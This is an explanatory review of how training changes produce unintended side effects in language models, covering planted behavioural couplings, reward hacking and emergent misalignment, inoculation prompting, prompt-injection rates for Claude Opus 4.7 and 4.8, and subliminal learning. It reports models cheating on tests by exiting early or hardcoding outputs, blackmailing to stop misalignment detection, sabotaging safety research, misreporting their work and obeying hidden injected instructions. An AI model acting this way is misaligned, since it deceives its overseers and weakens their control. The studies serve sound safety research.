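Ibrahim and colleagues had expected this result because people often avoid contradicting someone they want to be kind to. Warm language and agreement would therefore often occur together in the text that models learn from, and models would learn to link warmth with flattery during pretraining. The experiment doesn't test whether the link comes from pretraining, because it starts from finished models. Testing that requires controlling what a model reads before fine-tuning.

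### Planting a link between two behaviours

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, did this in October 2026. They use the term behavioural coupling for a relation in which training a model towards one behaviour also brings out another. They invented three characters with two behaviours each. Ducky, for instance, explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and also persuades people to give up their human friends. The experiment had two stages:

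1. The researchers trained a model on 1,000 documents about a character, mixed with about the same number of words of ordinary web text. The documents included encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. The model only had to predict the next word, as in pretraining.
2. They fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed one of the character's behaviours. For Ducky, these were rubber-duck explanations of science, with no mention of friendship.

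After the first stage, the models did not show the second behaviour in 100 sampled answers. Their scores on a mathematics test and a broad knowledge test hardly changed, and the largest drop was 2.2 percentage points. After both stages, the second behaviour appeared in 23 to 93 per cent of answers, depending on the character and the model (Qwen3.5‑9B or gpt‑oss‑20B). Models that went through only the second stage never showed it.

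The researchers then checked whether any fine-tuning would have had this effect. They took the Qwen models that had read the documents and trained them on similar behaviours, such as a preference for cats instead of one for owls. The second behaviour then appeared in at most 10 per cent of answers, compared with 49 to 93 per cent after training on the behaviour from the documents.

They also tested whether links can form a chain. They added 1,000 documents that paired a character's second behaviour with a third one, without naming the character. For Ducky, the third behaviour was recommending whisky as a birthday present for classmates. An automated check of all 8,098 documents found none that described the first and third behaviours together. Training on the first behaviour still brought out the third.

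| | Acaciawl | Quanquer | Ducky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour trained | Prefers owls | Prefers quantum research | Explains science like a rubber duck |
| Second behaviour | Prefers acacia trees | Aims to conquer humanity | Discourages human friendships |
| Second behaviour after training on a similar one | Cats 0%, eagles 9% | AI 0%, chemistry 10% | Schoolteacher 0%, Mickey Mouse 4% |
| Third behaviour | Names Gumi as its favourite city | Wants a Dyson sphere around Polaris | Recommends whisky for classmates |
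| Third behaviour after training on the first | 100% | 71% | 64% |

The chains make diagnosis harder. Someone tracing the whisky recommendations could search the training data for documents that mention both whisky and rubber ducks, but would find none, because the cause is the combination of two sets of documents.

The persona selection model predicts results like these, and Hahm and colleagues designed their experiment with it in mind. If an AI model has learned about a character with two traits, training answers that show one trait are evidence that the assistant is that character and has the other trait too. The documents did not say that the assistant was Ducky, so the model must have made that connection through fine-tuning.

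One result shows the limits of the gradient rule. The dot product is the same in both directions, so over a single step training on A should help B as much as training on B helps A. But when Hahm and colleagues trained on the second behaviour instead, the first appeared in 100 per cent of answers for Acaciawl, 97 per cent for Quanquer and none for Ducky. They suggest that the training answers against friendship were in an ordinary style, which may have taught the model not to talk like a duck. A behaviour can take many forms, and the gradients depend on the particular answers used in training.

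### Two models that behave alike can react differently to the same repair

Suppose a developer wants to fine-tune a chatbot to explain science more playfully. It has two candidate models, one of which was trained on the Ducky documents. In every test before fine-tuning, both explain science in an ordinary way and neither discourages friendships. After the same fine-tuning, only the Ducky-trained model starts telling users to drop their friends. The difference comes from earlier training that the tests did not reveal.

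The three-weight model from the discussion of causal tracing, where *w1* affects both *y* (through *w2*) and *z* (through *w3*), shows why this can happen even when two models agree on every input. Two sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs. Suppose a developer trains each model in small steps until *y* is 9 for *x* = 1, and never mentions *z*:

| Weights before (*w1*, *w2*, *w3*) | *y* and *z* before | *y* and *z* after |
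|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 | 6 and 10 | 9 and 13.1 |
| 1, 6, 10 | 6 and 10 | 9 and 14.8 |

The repair works equally well in both models, but the side effect on *z* is larger in the second. *w2* is larger there, so *y* responds more strongly to *w1*, and training changes *w1* by a larger proportion. An engineer could see this difference by reading the weights, but nobody can yet do that for a model with billions of them.

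The hidden link in Hahm and colleagues' models could sometimes be detected. When they instructed a model that had read the documents to show the first behaviour, without any further training, the second appeared in 45 to 56 per cent of its answers. It appeared in none of the answers from the model that hadn't read them. Steering the activations towards the first behaviour also brought out the second, at some layers and strengths. A tester may therefore find a problem before the training starts by asking the model to act as if it had already been repaired, but only if they also measure the right second behaviour. Someone who asks Ducky's model for rubber-duck science and grades only the science would miss the advice about friendship.

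Prevention has the same limitation. Hahm and colleagues trained models to make answers with the second behaviour less likely, and fine-tuning then no longer produced it in any of the three cases. They needed 1,000 examples of the second behaviour for this training, so they had to know in advance what it was. They describe the method as a proof of principle.

These experiments used models with 9 and 20 billion weights, and the researchers deliberately trained the links into them. Documents about the characters made up about half of the words in the first stage, far more than any single topic does in real pretraining. The instructions for writing the documents also presented each pair of behaviours as an established pattern. For Acaciawl, the instructions specified that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree, so part of the selectivity came from the documents. Hahm and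 colleagues leave open whether realistic pretraining data produces similar links. The warmth study suggests that it does produce some, in models as large as GPT‑4o, since training on kind replies made models more likely to agree with false beliefs, and nobody had deliberately trained in that link.

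## Repairs that move, hide or replace a failure

Hahm and colleagues knew in advance which other behaviour a repair might bring out, but developers seldom do. They may remove one failure and then find another, or find the same one somewhere else. Machine-learning researchers call this whack-a-mole, after the fairground game.

It can happen in three ways, and each looks like success at first.

| What the repair did | What the developer sees | What would reveal the problem |
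|---|---|---|
| It left the failure in place in situations that its training did not cover. | Good results in the situations it did cover | Tests in other situations |
| It made the failure harder to see. | Good results in the usual tests | Evidence of a kind that the repair did not affect |
| It removed a cause that also supported something useful. | The target failure is gone | Tests of the useful skill |

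Broad enough tests can detect both poor generalisation, where the failure survives in other situations, and poor preservation, where the model loses a skill. A hidden failure is harder to deal with because it makes the measurements wrong.

### An earlier case from image recognition

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) describes this pattern in image classifiers. The researchers made pictures that usually showed city cars against city backgrounds, beside city objects such as fire hydrants, and country cars in country surroundings. A classifier could therefore guess the type of car from the background or the object without looking at the car. After ordinary training, accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points when only the background was misleading. Four repair methods that received labels for the object reduced the classifier's reliance on it, but the loss from a misleading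 background grew to between 19.1 and 60.2 points. When they received labels for both shortcuts, all four methods reduced reliance on both. Li and colleagues' own method did too, but it requires the repairer to know in advance what kinds of shortcut there are.

Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another. Suppose a program labels pictures "city" or "country" using three clues, the car, the background and the object. Each clue is worth +1 for "city" and −1 for "country", and the program answers "city" if the weighted sum is positive. In the training pictures all three clues agree, so training that starts from zero and changes the three weights equally gives each a weight of 1/3. If a developer forces the background's weight to zero and trains again, the other two rise to 1/2. Now take a city car on a city background with a cow beside it. The original program scores it 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/3 =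 1/3 and correctly answers "city". The repaired program scores it 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, which favors neither answer. The object's weight grew, although the developer didn't change it directly, because retraining fitted the same pictures with two clues instead of three.

The introduction to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that real data contain several shortcuts and that any collection of corrective examples covers only some of them. It also cites earlier work on a more basic obstacle. Two explanations of how the data arose can fit the training data perfectly and still disagree about which clue will remain reliable elsewhere, so that knowledge has to come from outside the data.

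### Safety training that covers only conversations

In reinforcement learning, a model can earn a high score without doing the task, for example by writing a program that exits before the tests run. Researchers call this reward hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that models that learned to reward hack on programming tasks also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage safety research. This is another form of emergent misalignment, and it started from a fault that is common in ordinary training.

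MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave such a model safety training with ordinary chat-style prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in tests that resembled conversations but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and acts over many steps. This is probably because the training used only conversations and never penalised sabotage of program files, so the model could satisfy it by behaving well only when chatting. More varied safety training worked, which supports this explanation.

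The gap can grow without any change to the model. Suppose safety training cuts harmful behaviour from 20 to 1 per cent in conversations and leaves it at 20 per cent in agentic tasks. If a fifth of the model's use is agentic, the overall rate is

*0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%*

If agentic tasks later make up 60 per cent of the model's use, its overall failure rate rises to 12.4 per cent, but a test made only of conversations would still give 1 per cent. A developer who repairs a chatbot and then sells it as a programming agent therefore has to test the repair again.

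Two other remedies prevented the misalignment. One was to stop the model from reward hacking. The other was inoculation prompting, which in this case meant telling the model in its training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently reproduced the misalignment and tested both of these remedies. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so the model had a strong incentive to cheat. The system prompt hinted at two ways of doing so: exiting before the tests ran, and writing the expected outputs directly into the program. The researchers then measured misalignment with three tests:

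- An automated auditor drew the model into 101 invented scenarios and a second model scored its behaviour.
- In an office scenario, the model had the chance to blackmail someone to stop the company from installing a system that could detect misaligned AI.
- As a trading assistant, the model could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules, which would lead the company to expand the AI's role.

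By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so in nearly 100 per cent of cases, and their misalignment scores rose along with the cheating. The scores did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Misalignment stayed low when the researchers closed the loopholes in the programming tasks, and also when they used an inoculation prompt that described reward hacking as aligned behaviour in this case.

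Closing the loopholes prevents both the cheating and its spread, but a developer has to find every loophole, and thousands of training tasks may contain many. Inoculation prompting works even if the developer doesn't find them, but the model still learns to cheat, and Jose and Stastny note that the prompt can speed up that learning. So inoculation alone does not repair a model whose users complain that it fakes test results.

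The evidence for inoculation is also mixed. Golechha and colleagues (2026) built their own version of the experiment and found no measurable benefit on the models they tested. Jose and Stastny ran their main experiment five times for each condition, so chance is an unlikely explanation for their result, but repeating the experiment does not show that the same prompt would work on another model.

### A model that only looks repaired

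Training against a signal that people use to monitor a model can teach it to conceal a behaviour without giving it up.

A repair can also look successful when nobody has trained against the tests. Inoculation prompting has to be part of the training in which the cheating occurs, so Jose and Stastny wanted a way to protect a model in advance against later training by someone else. They generated about 56,000 documents, some 200 million tokens, that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses in their systems. They then trained Llama on a mixture of these and an equal number of ordinary documents.

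The model seemed to accept the idea. It described reward hacking more favourably when asked directly, and it applied the idea in related tasks. It held to the idea when challenged by hostile prompts and a debating opponent. It was also more lenient when judging the cheating answers it would later learn from. A developer who relied on these tests would have considered the model protected.

The researchers then ran the same reinforcement learning as before. The model learned to cheat faster and became more misaligned than models that had never read the documents. Its runs ended with combined misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the unprotected models. Part of the gap existed before the reinforcement learning, because the documents alone had made the model more willing to act against the monitoring system. The gap remained statistically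 significant when the researchers left out the test of that willingness.

Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents, which were supposed to break the link between reward hacking and bad character, strengthened it instead. Whatever attitude towards cheating the model learned from them, it had also read much more about cheating.

A second experiment shows that documents can steer later training in other cases. The researchers used a new set of documents to link reward hacking to particular ethical views, and models that later learned to cheat then expressed those views, much as in the result with Ducky. Jose and Stastny conclude that creating a new link is easier than overriding one the model already has. In both experiments the model had appeared to absorb the intended belief, so the tests of belief did not distinguish the repair that worked from the one that backfired. The difference appeared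 only with the later training.

This evidence comes from one model and short training runs, and the researchers limit their conclusion to the scale they tested. Jose and Stastny also mention related work by Korbak and colleagues (2026), who trained models on material about good AI behaviour before the usual post-training. The benefits often did not survive that post-training and did not carry over to more realistic tests. The durability measure from He and colleagues would have caught such a loss if the testers had a later round of training to measure it with.

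### Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8

OpenAI lost little by removing the reward behind the goblins, but Anthropic had a harder choice with Claude, its family of models. Anthropic had trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile AI agents. In its *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, which reports the tests done before release, Anthropic writes that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". It therefore removed the training for Opus 4.8.

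Anthropic gives this explanation when discussing Vending-Bench 2, an Andon Labs test in which a model manages a simulated shop. Opus 4.8 did not show the misbehaviour that Opus 4.7 had shown, but it ran the business less successfully. Scammers fooled it more easily, and it negotiated worse deals with other agents. Anthropic says it is working on training to improve the model's business ability while keeping it honest.

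The passage does not explain why business training made the model less honest. One plausible reason is that successful bargaining often involves bluffing and hiding one's limits, so rewarding it may also strengthen a general habit of misleading people. If so, the dishonesty and the bargaining skill came partly from the same training, and removing that training would remove both.

Opus 4.8 does much better on Anthropic's tests of honesty:

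- It gave dishonest reports of its own programming work about a fifth as often as Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, and about a seventeenth as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6.
- It never passed on flawed results without criticism in a test of that behaviour, the first Claude model to achieve this.
- Its rate of overconfidence was a tenth of Opus 4.7's.
- It was about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to let flaws in its own code pass without comment, according to Anthropic's launch announcement.

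These gains are large, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of them came from removing the training, because the two models differ in other ways too.

The model may have become better at meeting the tests rather than more honest. Anthropic's greatest concern during training was that Opus 4.8 increasingly speculated about how its work would be graded. In roughly 0.1 per cent of training episodes, it reasoned about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task. Mythos Preview, which reviewed the assessment at Anthropic's request, noted that no test looked specifically for a model that behaves well only to satisfy its training. Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be desirable. However, it found that the speculation did not lead to more misbehaviour, and that suppressing the model's internal signs that it knew it was being tested changed its behaviour only modestly.

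The results on security are less favourable. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in material that an agent reads while working, such as a line in an email telling it to forward private messages. Anthropic and its testing partner Gray Swan attacked the models in several settings. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against models that reason before answering. "Safeguards" are extra detectors that Anthropic runs alongside the model in most of its agent products.

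| Attack | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 with safeguards | Opus 4.8 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, within 100 attempts | 6.0% | 9.6% | – | – |
| Programming, each attempt | 2.34% | 7.03% | 0.43% | 2.09% |
| Programming, within 200 attempts | 60.0% | 57.5% | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Computer use, each attempt | 0.46% | 7.14% | 0.61% | 5.11% |
| Computer use, within 200 attempts | 7.14% | 50.0% | 14.29% | 57.1% |
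| Browser, each attempt | 40.0% | 31.5% | 4.2% | 0.5% |

The largest decline is in computer use, where the model operates a graphical desktop. A single attempt was about 15 times as likely to succeed against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 4.7. Given 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 7 of the 14 test cases, compared with 1 for Opus 4.7. Fourteen cases is a small sample, but a rise from 1 to 7 is hard to dismiss as noise. The smaller change in tool use is less certain, because Anthropic says current models have nearly saturated that benchmark and its results are noisy.

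Opus 4.8 did better in the browser, but professional testers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and reused them on the other models, so the results may understate Opus 4.8's own weaknesses.

Outside commentators have inferred that the removed training also explains the weaker resistance to prompt injection. The guess is reasonable because part of that training dealt with hostile agents, and hidden instructions exploit the same willingness to trust. Anthropic's explanation of the removal covers the scams and poor deals but does not make this link. The guess would also have to explain why resistance fell sharply in computer use but improved in the browser. Someone could test it by training a second version of Opus 4.8 with the removed training included and comparing how well the two versions resist prompt injection.

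Other results are also mixed. When people asked Opus 4.8 for malicious work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, it refused 95.08 per cent of the time, up from 91.15 per cent. When they asked for harmful tasks on a desktop, refusals fell from 89.29 to 81.70 per cent. Anthropic says refusals fell because the new model is more willing to start a task without examining its purpose. That willingness has no obvious connection to business training.

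Anthropic argues that the overall result is acceptable. It says that its safeguards close the gap between the two models in practice, and that in programming Opus 4.8 strikes a better balance than Opus 4.7 between resisting attacks and avoiding false positives, where a model mistakes harmless material for an attack and disrupts legitimate work. This comparison doesn't weigh the gain in honesty against the loss of security. The claim about safeguards fits the browser results, but on the desktop, individual attack attempts still succeeded about eight times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 4.7 with safeguards on.

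The same weights serve people who use the model in different ways, and whether the removal was right depends on the use. Someone who asks the model to write and check code benefits from the honest reports, but someone who lets it operate a computer and read email from strangers has more reason to prefer the old version, or a different model for that job.

### Calmer models that miss more mistakes

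Anthropic's two models differ in too many ways to show what each change made worse. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compares five kinds of training on one model, Google's open Gemma 3 27B. The paper uses "functional welfare" to mean the welfare-like ways a model's behaviour varies with how well it seems to be doing at its goals, and leaves open whether a model has feelings.

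The target failure was rule-breaking after repeated rejection. The researchers told the model up to seven times that its answers were wrong, regardless of what it had written. They then gave it a chance to misbehave, for example by claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle, opening a forbidden answer key, agreeing with a false statement or giving up. After seven rejections it misbehaved in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 49 per cent after seven neutral replies. Almost all of the increase came from opening the answer key, which became 38 percentage points more common.

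For three of the repairs, the researchers fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions to 6,000 school mathematics problems, rewritten as narration in a calm or neutral tone. Two of these repairs also included 1,500 review exercises in which the model found and corrected a planted mistake. The fourth repair trained the model towards a joyful character. The fifth used documents that described failure differently.

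The researchers had every version continue the same conversations, in which the original model had already faced seven rejections. They also measured how often each version corrected a wrong step they had inserted into a mathematical solution. The table gives the change from the original model in percentage points.

| Training | Misbehaviour after rejection | Wrong steps repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Calm narration with review | −18.5 | +3.3 to +5.5 |
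| Neutral narration with review | −16.3 | About the same |
| Calm narration without review | −11.7 | −2.0 to −3.2 |
| Joyful character | −29.2 | −5.2 |
| Documents about failure | −39.1 | −22.7 |

The two methods that reduced misbehaviour most also did the most damage to error correction. In a separate test, the joyful model caught 24.5 per cent of planted errors, compared with 40.5 per cent for the original. The model trained on documents missed more real errors and raised more false alarms, marking 21 per cent of correct solutions for correction, up from 10 per cent.

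These were also the only two methods that clearly reduced the extra misbehaviour caused by rejection. The narration methods improved behaviour about as much after neutral conversations as after rejection, so they made the model better behaved in general without removing its particular weakness to rejection. A developer who looked only at the target failure would choose the documents.

One possible explanation is that a model needs some reaction to failure to look for its mistakes, so training that makes failure seem unimportant weakens both the rule-breaking and the checking. The experiment does not test this. Jhaveri and colleagues warn that such training must not damage a model's ability to judge how well it is doing. They also found that rejection itself did not make the model worse at correcting errors, so the repairs caused the damage.

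Mixing in examples of a skill helped protect it, which is consistent with the gradient rule. Changing the tone from calm to neutral made little difference, but leaving out the review exercises reduced error correction. The versions with review still removed less of the misbehaviour than the joyful character or the documents did.

The study covers only one model. The researchers repeated the training only for the narration methods, so the joyful model's loss of 5.2 points, just over the 5-point limit they had set, could be partly chance. The loss of 22.7 points from the documents is much harder to explain by chance, though it also comes from a single run.

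### A software fix that exposed another bug

Repairing one failure can make another appear, even when engineers can read the code they are repairing. In August and September 2025, three bugs in the software that runs Claude made some of its answers worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Claude's training and weights were not the cause. One of the bugs became visible because the engineers had correctly repaired something else.

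To write each token, the software calculates a probability for every candidate and then chooses among the most likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic found that on one type of chip, the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list when the temperature, which sets how random the choice is, was zero. At that setting, the software should have picked that token. The engineers added a workaround.

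They later traced the fault to a mismatch in number formats. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit ones, so they could rank different tokens first. For instance, probabilities of 0.3001 and 0.3008 both round to about 0.3008 in the 16-bit format and tie, while in the 32-bit format the second is larger. In late August 2025 the engineers deployed code that removed the mismatch. They also removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause.

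The workaround had been hiding a second bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together. The bug was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

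The diagnosis and repair of the first bug were correct. The workaround had a second effect that nobody could have recorded, because nobody had noticed it. Developers of language models take a similar risk when they remove an old instruction from a system prompt, or an old set of examples from the training data, because the problem it addressed is gone. OpenAI's instruction against goblins is a workaround of this kind.

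Anthropic's tests before and after the change did not reveal the problem. The company says Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so occasional wrong tokens barely affected the scores. Two other bugs were causing different symptoms on different systems at the same time, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. User complaints had prompted the investigation and continued to guide it.

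The company withdrew the new code for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September. It did the same for Claude Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the bug there. Like OpenAI's rollback of GPT‑4o, these withdrawals did not require a full explanation of the failure. For a lasting repair, the company's engineers isolated the bug in a short program that reproduced it, sent the program to the engineers who had developed the approximate method, and replaced that method with an exact but slightly less efficient one. Nobody can yet isolate and replace a fault in a model's weights in this way.

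## Predicting what a training change will do

According to *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic discovered only after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that business training had made the model less honest. A developer can learn about such a side effect sooner by predicting it from the data, the model and the training method before any weights change, or by trying the change on a copy of the model and testing the result.

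Trying a small change takes little computing. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights in 28 to 42 minutes on a single chip. A full round of post-training takes far more computing, and lasted nine days for the larger Olmo 3 model. In both cases, the tests reveal only the side effects that somebody thought to measure. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, point out that the developer also has to create a misbehaving model before it can detect the misbehavior.

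A forecast avoids the training run and can suggest which behaviours to test. But a false alarm may lead the developer to throw away useful data, and a missed effect can still reach users.

### Building datasets with surprising side effects

Forecasters need examples with known outcomes. Ye and colleagues, who work at the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, list only about 90 earlier datasets with surprising side effects, such as insecure code that makes a model malicious. They set out to produce thousands more. Such a dataset must have three properties:

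- **Elicitation:** training on the dataset makes the model show a particular behaviour more often. The trained model answers 75 to 96 test questions, most of which do not mention the behaviour. An AI judge scores each answer 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 for how clearly it shows the behaviour, and the scores are averaged. The dataset counts only if this average exceeds the upper end of the original model's 95 per cent confidence interval.
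- **Naturalness:** the dataset reads like ordinary post-training data. An AI judge compares datasets two at a time and picks the more ordinary one, and the results give each dataset a rating, as in chess.
- **Surprise:** someone who reads the dataset does not expect the behaviour. Three OpenAI models read each dataset and pick the behaviour from a list of eight, and the measure is the share of them that pick wrongly. In a harder version, Claude Opus 4.8 names up to four possible side effects without a list.

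The eight behaviours were encouraging self-harm, treating drink-driving as normal, threatening the user, resisting shutdown, speaking as if from the nineteenth century, losing composure under criticism, pushing academic careers, and siding with a superior alien civilisation against humanity.

The researchers first searched for candidate datasets, each with about 150 questions and answers, using a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and a cheap judge. In one of their four methods, an AI model wrote 200 descriptions of possible datasets, kept the most successful and altered them slightly, for 40 generations per behaviour. This method alone took about 190,000 fine-tuning runs. Another method trained a model to rewrite ordinary answers so that they pushed towards the behaviour. In the last two, a model with the trait wrote or selected harmless-looking answers.

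A search of this kind tends to find candidates that exploit weaknesses in its own judge. Ye and colleagues therefore rejudged the 9,119 candidates with stronger models that the search had never used, and 6,575 passed.

One dataset that passed covers thickening a beef stew, fixing a printer and the architects of the Hagia Sophia. After training on it, 5 of the model's 80 answers encouraged self-harm to some degree. All three OpenAI models picked the wrong behaviour for this dataset, and for 20 per cent of the collection overall. Three independent random guessers would all be wrong 67 per cent of the time, so the data often contained clues that the models could use.

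To test whether the effects depended on Qwen3-1.7B, the researchers trained five other models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on every dataset. The behaviour rose significantly in all five for 72 per cent of the datasets. This share was 84 per cent for datasets whose effect the three auditors had predicted and 53 per cent for those that all three had missed.

These figures may be somewhat high. Ye and colleagues later found that fine-tuning on ordinary data was enough to pass their threshold for some behaviours. They adopted a stricter threshold for an extended collection of 18 behaviours and retrained Qwen3-1.7B on 540 of the collection's datasets. Only 66 per cent of these datasets produced their intended behaviour again, and those that failed mostly had weak effects to begin with.

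### Researchers against a frontier model

Ye and colleagues then asked 25 machine-learning researchers to predict the side effects of 64 datasets from the first collection. Each participant read eight of them, plus one with an obvious effect to check attention, and chose from the eight behaviours. Four participants failed the check. The other 21 made 168 predictions and spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset.

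The researchers had planned to count only the intended behaviour as correct. After the study they found that every dataset also brought out at least one other behaviour, so they counted those answers as correct too. Even with eight options, a random guess was then right about half the time.

| What counts as correct | Random guess | Participants | GPT‑5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour that the dataset brings out | 50% | 63% | 86% |
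| Only the intended behaviour | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

GPT‑5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, clearly beat the participants under both rules, but its score in the first row overstates its skill. When it missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resists shutdown", and 43 of the 64 datasets produced that behaviour. Someone who always gave that answer without reading the datasets would have scored 67 per cent, more than the participants did. The second row is better evidence that the model could detect something specific in the data.

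The result does not show that developers can barely predict the effects of their own changes. Ye and colleagues built the datasets to look harmless and chose the 64 to cover a range of difficulty. Each had about 150 examples, far fewer than a commercial model's post-training data. The participants were also not predicting the effects of changes to their own training pipeline, whereas a developer's engineers know what earlier changes did and can look at the model, the rest of the training data and the reward signals.

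In other ways the test was easier than real work. It offered a short list of possible effects, and every dataset had an effect, so the participants never had to decide whether there was one. Without a list, Claude Opus 4.8 fully matched the intended behaviour with one of its four guesses for 19 per cent of the whole collection. The match was partial for 37 per cent and weak for 25 per cent, and there was no match for the remaining 19 per cent.

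### Forecasting whether anything will go wrong

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets, some harmless and some containing misbehaviour, and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. Forecasters estimated the probability that a given dataset would make a given failure significantly more common in a given model. Each forecaster's score was the chance that a case where this happened received a higher estimate than one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect ranking scores 1.

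The leading AI models scored only between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked directly. In a version of the test with equal numbers of both outcomes, GPT‑5.6 Sol was right 48.8 per cent of the time. It did much better in Ye and colleagues' test, so it may sometimes be able to recognise which effect a dataset has when told that there is one, but be unable to tell whether there is one. This is a guess, because the two tests differ in other ways too. Models predicting changes in their own behaviour scored 0.448, slightly worse than chance.

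Chen and colleagues did better by dividing the task. Their forecaster uses four numbers:

- how often this kind of failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how consistently the new data push towards it, as rated by an AI model that reads the data
- the strongest push in the data towards any of the failures
- how often the model already shows the failure before training

A simple formula fitted to earlier results combines these numbers. It scored 0.80 on models stronger than any it was fitted to, and on new datasets. It relied mostly on the third number, so it is better at identifying data that make a model worse overall than at predicting one particular failure.

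The prediction method was right 69.7 per cent of the time in the balanced test. Suppose it is equally accurate whether or not a failure will appear. Failures appeared in about 22 per cent of the test cases, so among 100 cases it would catch about 15 of 22 failures and raise about 23 false alarms. Only about 40 per cent of its warnings would be correct. That is good enough for deciding which datasets to test first, but not for rejecting data on a warning alone.

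Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions, and only after supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. When they used the forecasts to filter real training data, the resulting models usually did better on those questions, but it was unclear whether they also did better in open-ended conversations.

### When reading the data cannot reveal the effect

Ye and colleagues took two of their methods from research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues first reported it in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the experiment in four steps:

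1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
2. The teacher answers unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.
3. The researchers fine-tune a "student" model on these requests and answers.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often says cats, even though its training data contains only numbers and no one could find the preference by reading them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT‑4o and the GPT‑4.1 models, and also in an open Qwen model.

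Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the shared origin of the two models. If teacher and student start with the same weights, a small step towards imitating the teacher's output on any subject also moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction. A model with two adjustable weights, *a* and *b*, shows why. It produces a number *N* and a liking for cats *C*:

*N = a + 2b, C = 3b*

Both weights start at 1, so *N* and *C* are both 3. Training the teacher to like cats raises its *b* to 1.2, which raises its *C* to 3.6 and also its *N* to 3.4. The student then trains only on the teacher's number, until its own *N* is 3.4. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its effect on *N*, so the student's *a* becomes 1.08 and its *b* becomes 1.16. This raises the student's *C* to 3.48, although nobody trained it on cats.

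A student with a different origin might calculate *C = 5 − 2b*. It starts with the same outputs, and the same training on numbers changes *a* and *b* in the same way, but its *C* falls to 2.68. Predicting the effect requires knowing how the student relates to the model that wrote the data.

A later paper, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), shows that a shared origin matters a great deal but is not necessary. It trained students on number sequences from teachers that liked a particular animal. The table covers small Pythia models, most with 160 million weights, except for the last row, which pairs Pythia with OLMo. It gives the share of runs in which the student came to prefer the animal more than any comparison student did, and the median rise in that preference in those runs.

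| Teacher and student | Share of runs | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in another order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Shared origin mattered less when the student was trained on the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next token, a method some developers use to train small models from large ones. Preferences then passed between different models about as readily as within one.

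Tang and colleagues also found that two teacher models with an equally strong preference could pass on very different amounts of it, depending on the documents that had taught them the preference. Someone checking model-written data may therefore need to know how the model that wrote it was trained. The researchers studied only harmless preferences, mostly in very small models.

In some models, part of the signal lies in how often the teacher uses each number. Numbers drawn at random with the same frequencies as the teacher's kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. An inspector could notice unusual frequencies but not tell from them which trait they carry.

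OpenAI could find the goblins by searching its fine-tuning data for creature words because the habit was visible in the text. The same search would miss a trait passed on by subliminal learning, which doesn't show in the text.

### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. The obvious method, retraining without one example at a time, is impossible for millions of examples. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics into deep learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. For a model trained on *n* examples, the estimate for removing example *z* is

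*change in loss on q ≈ (1/n) · gq · (H⁻¹ gz)*

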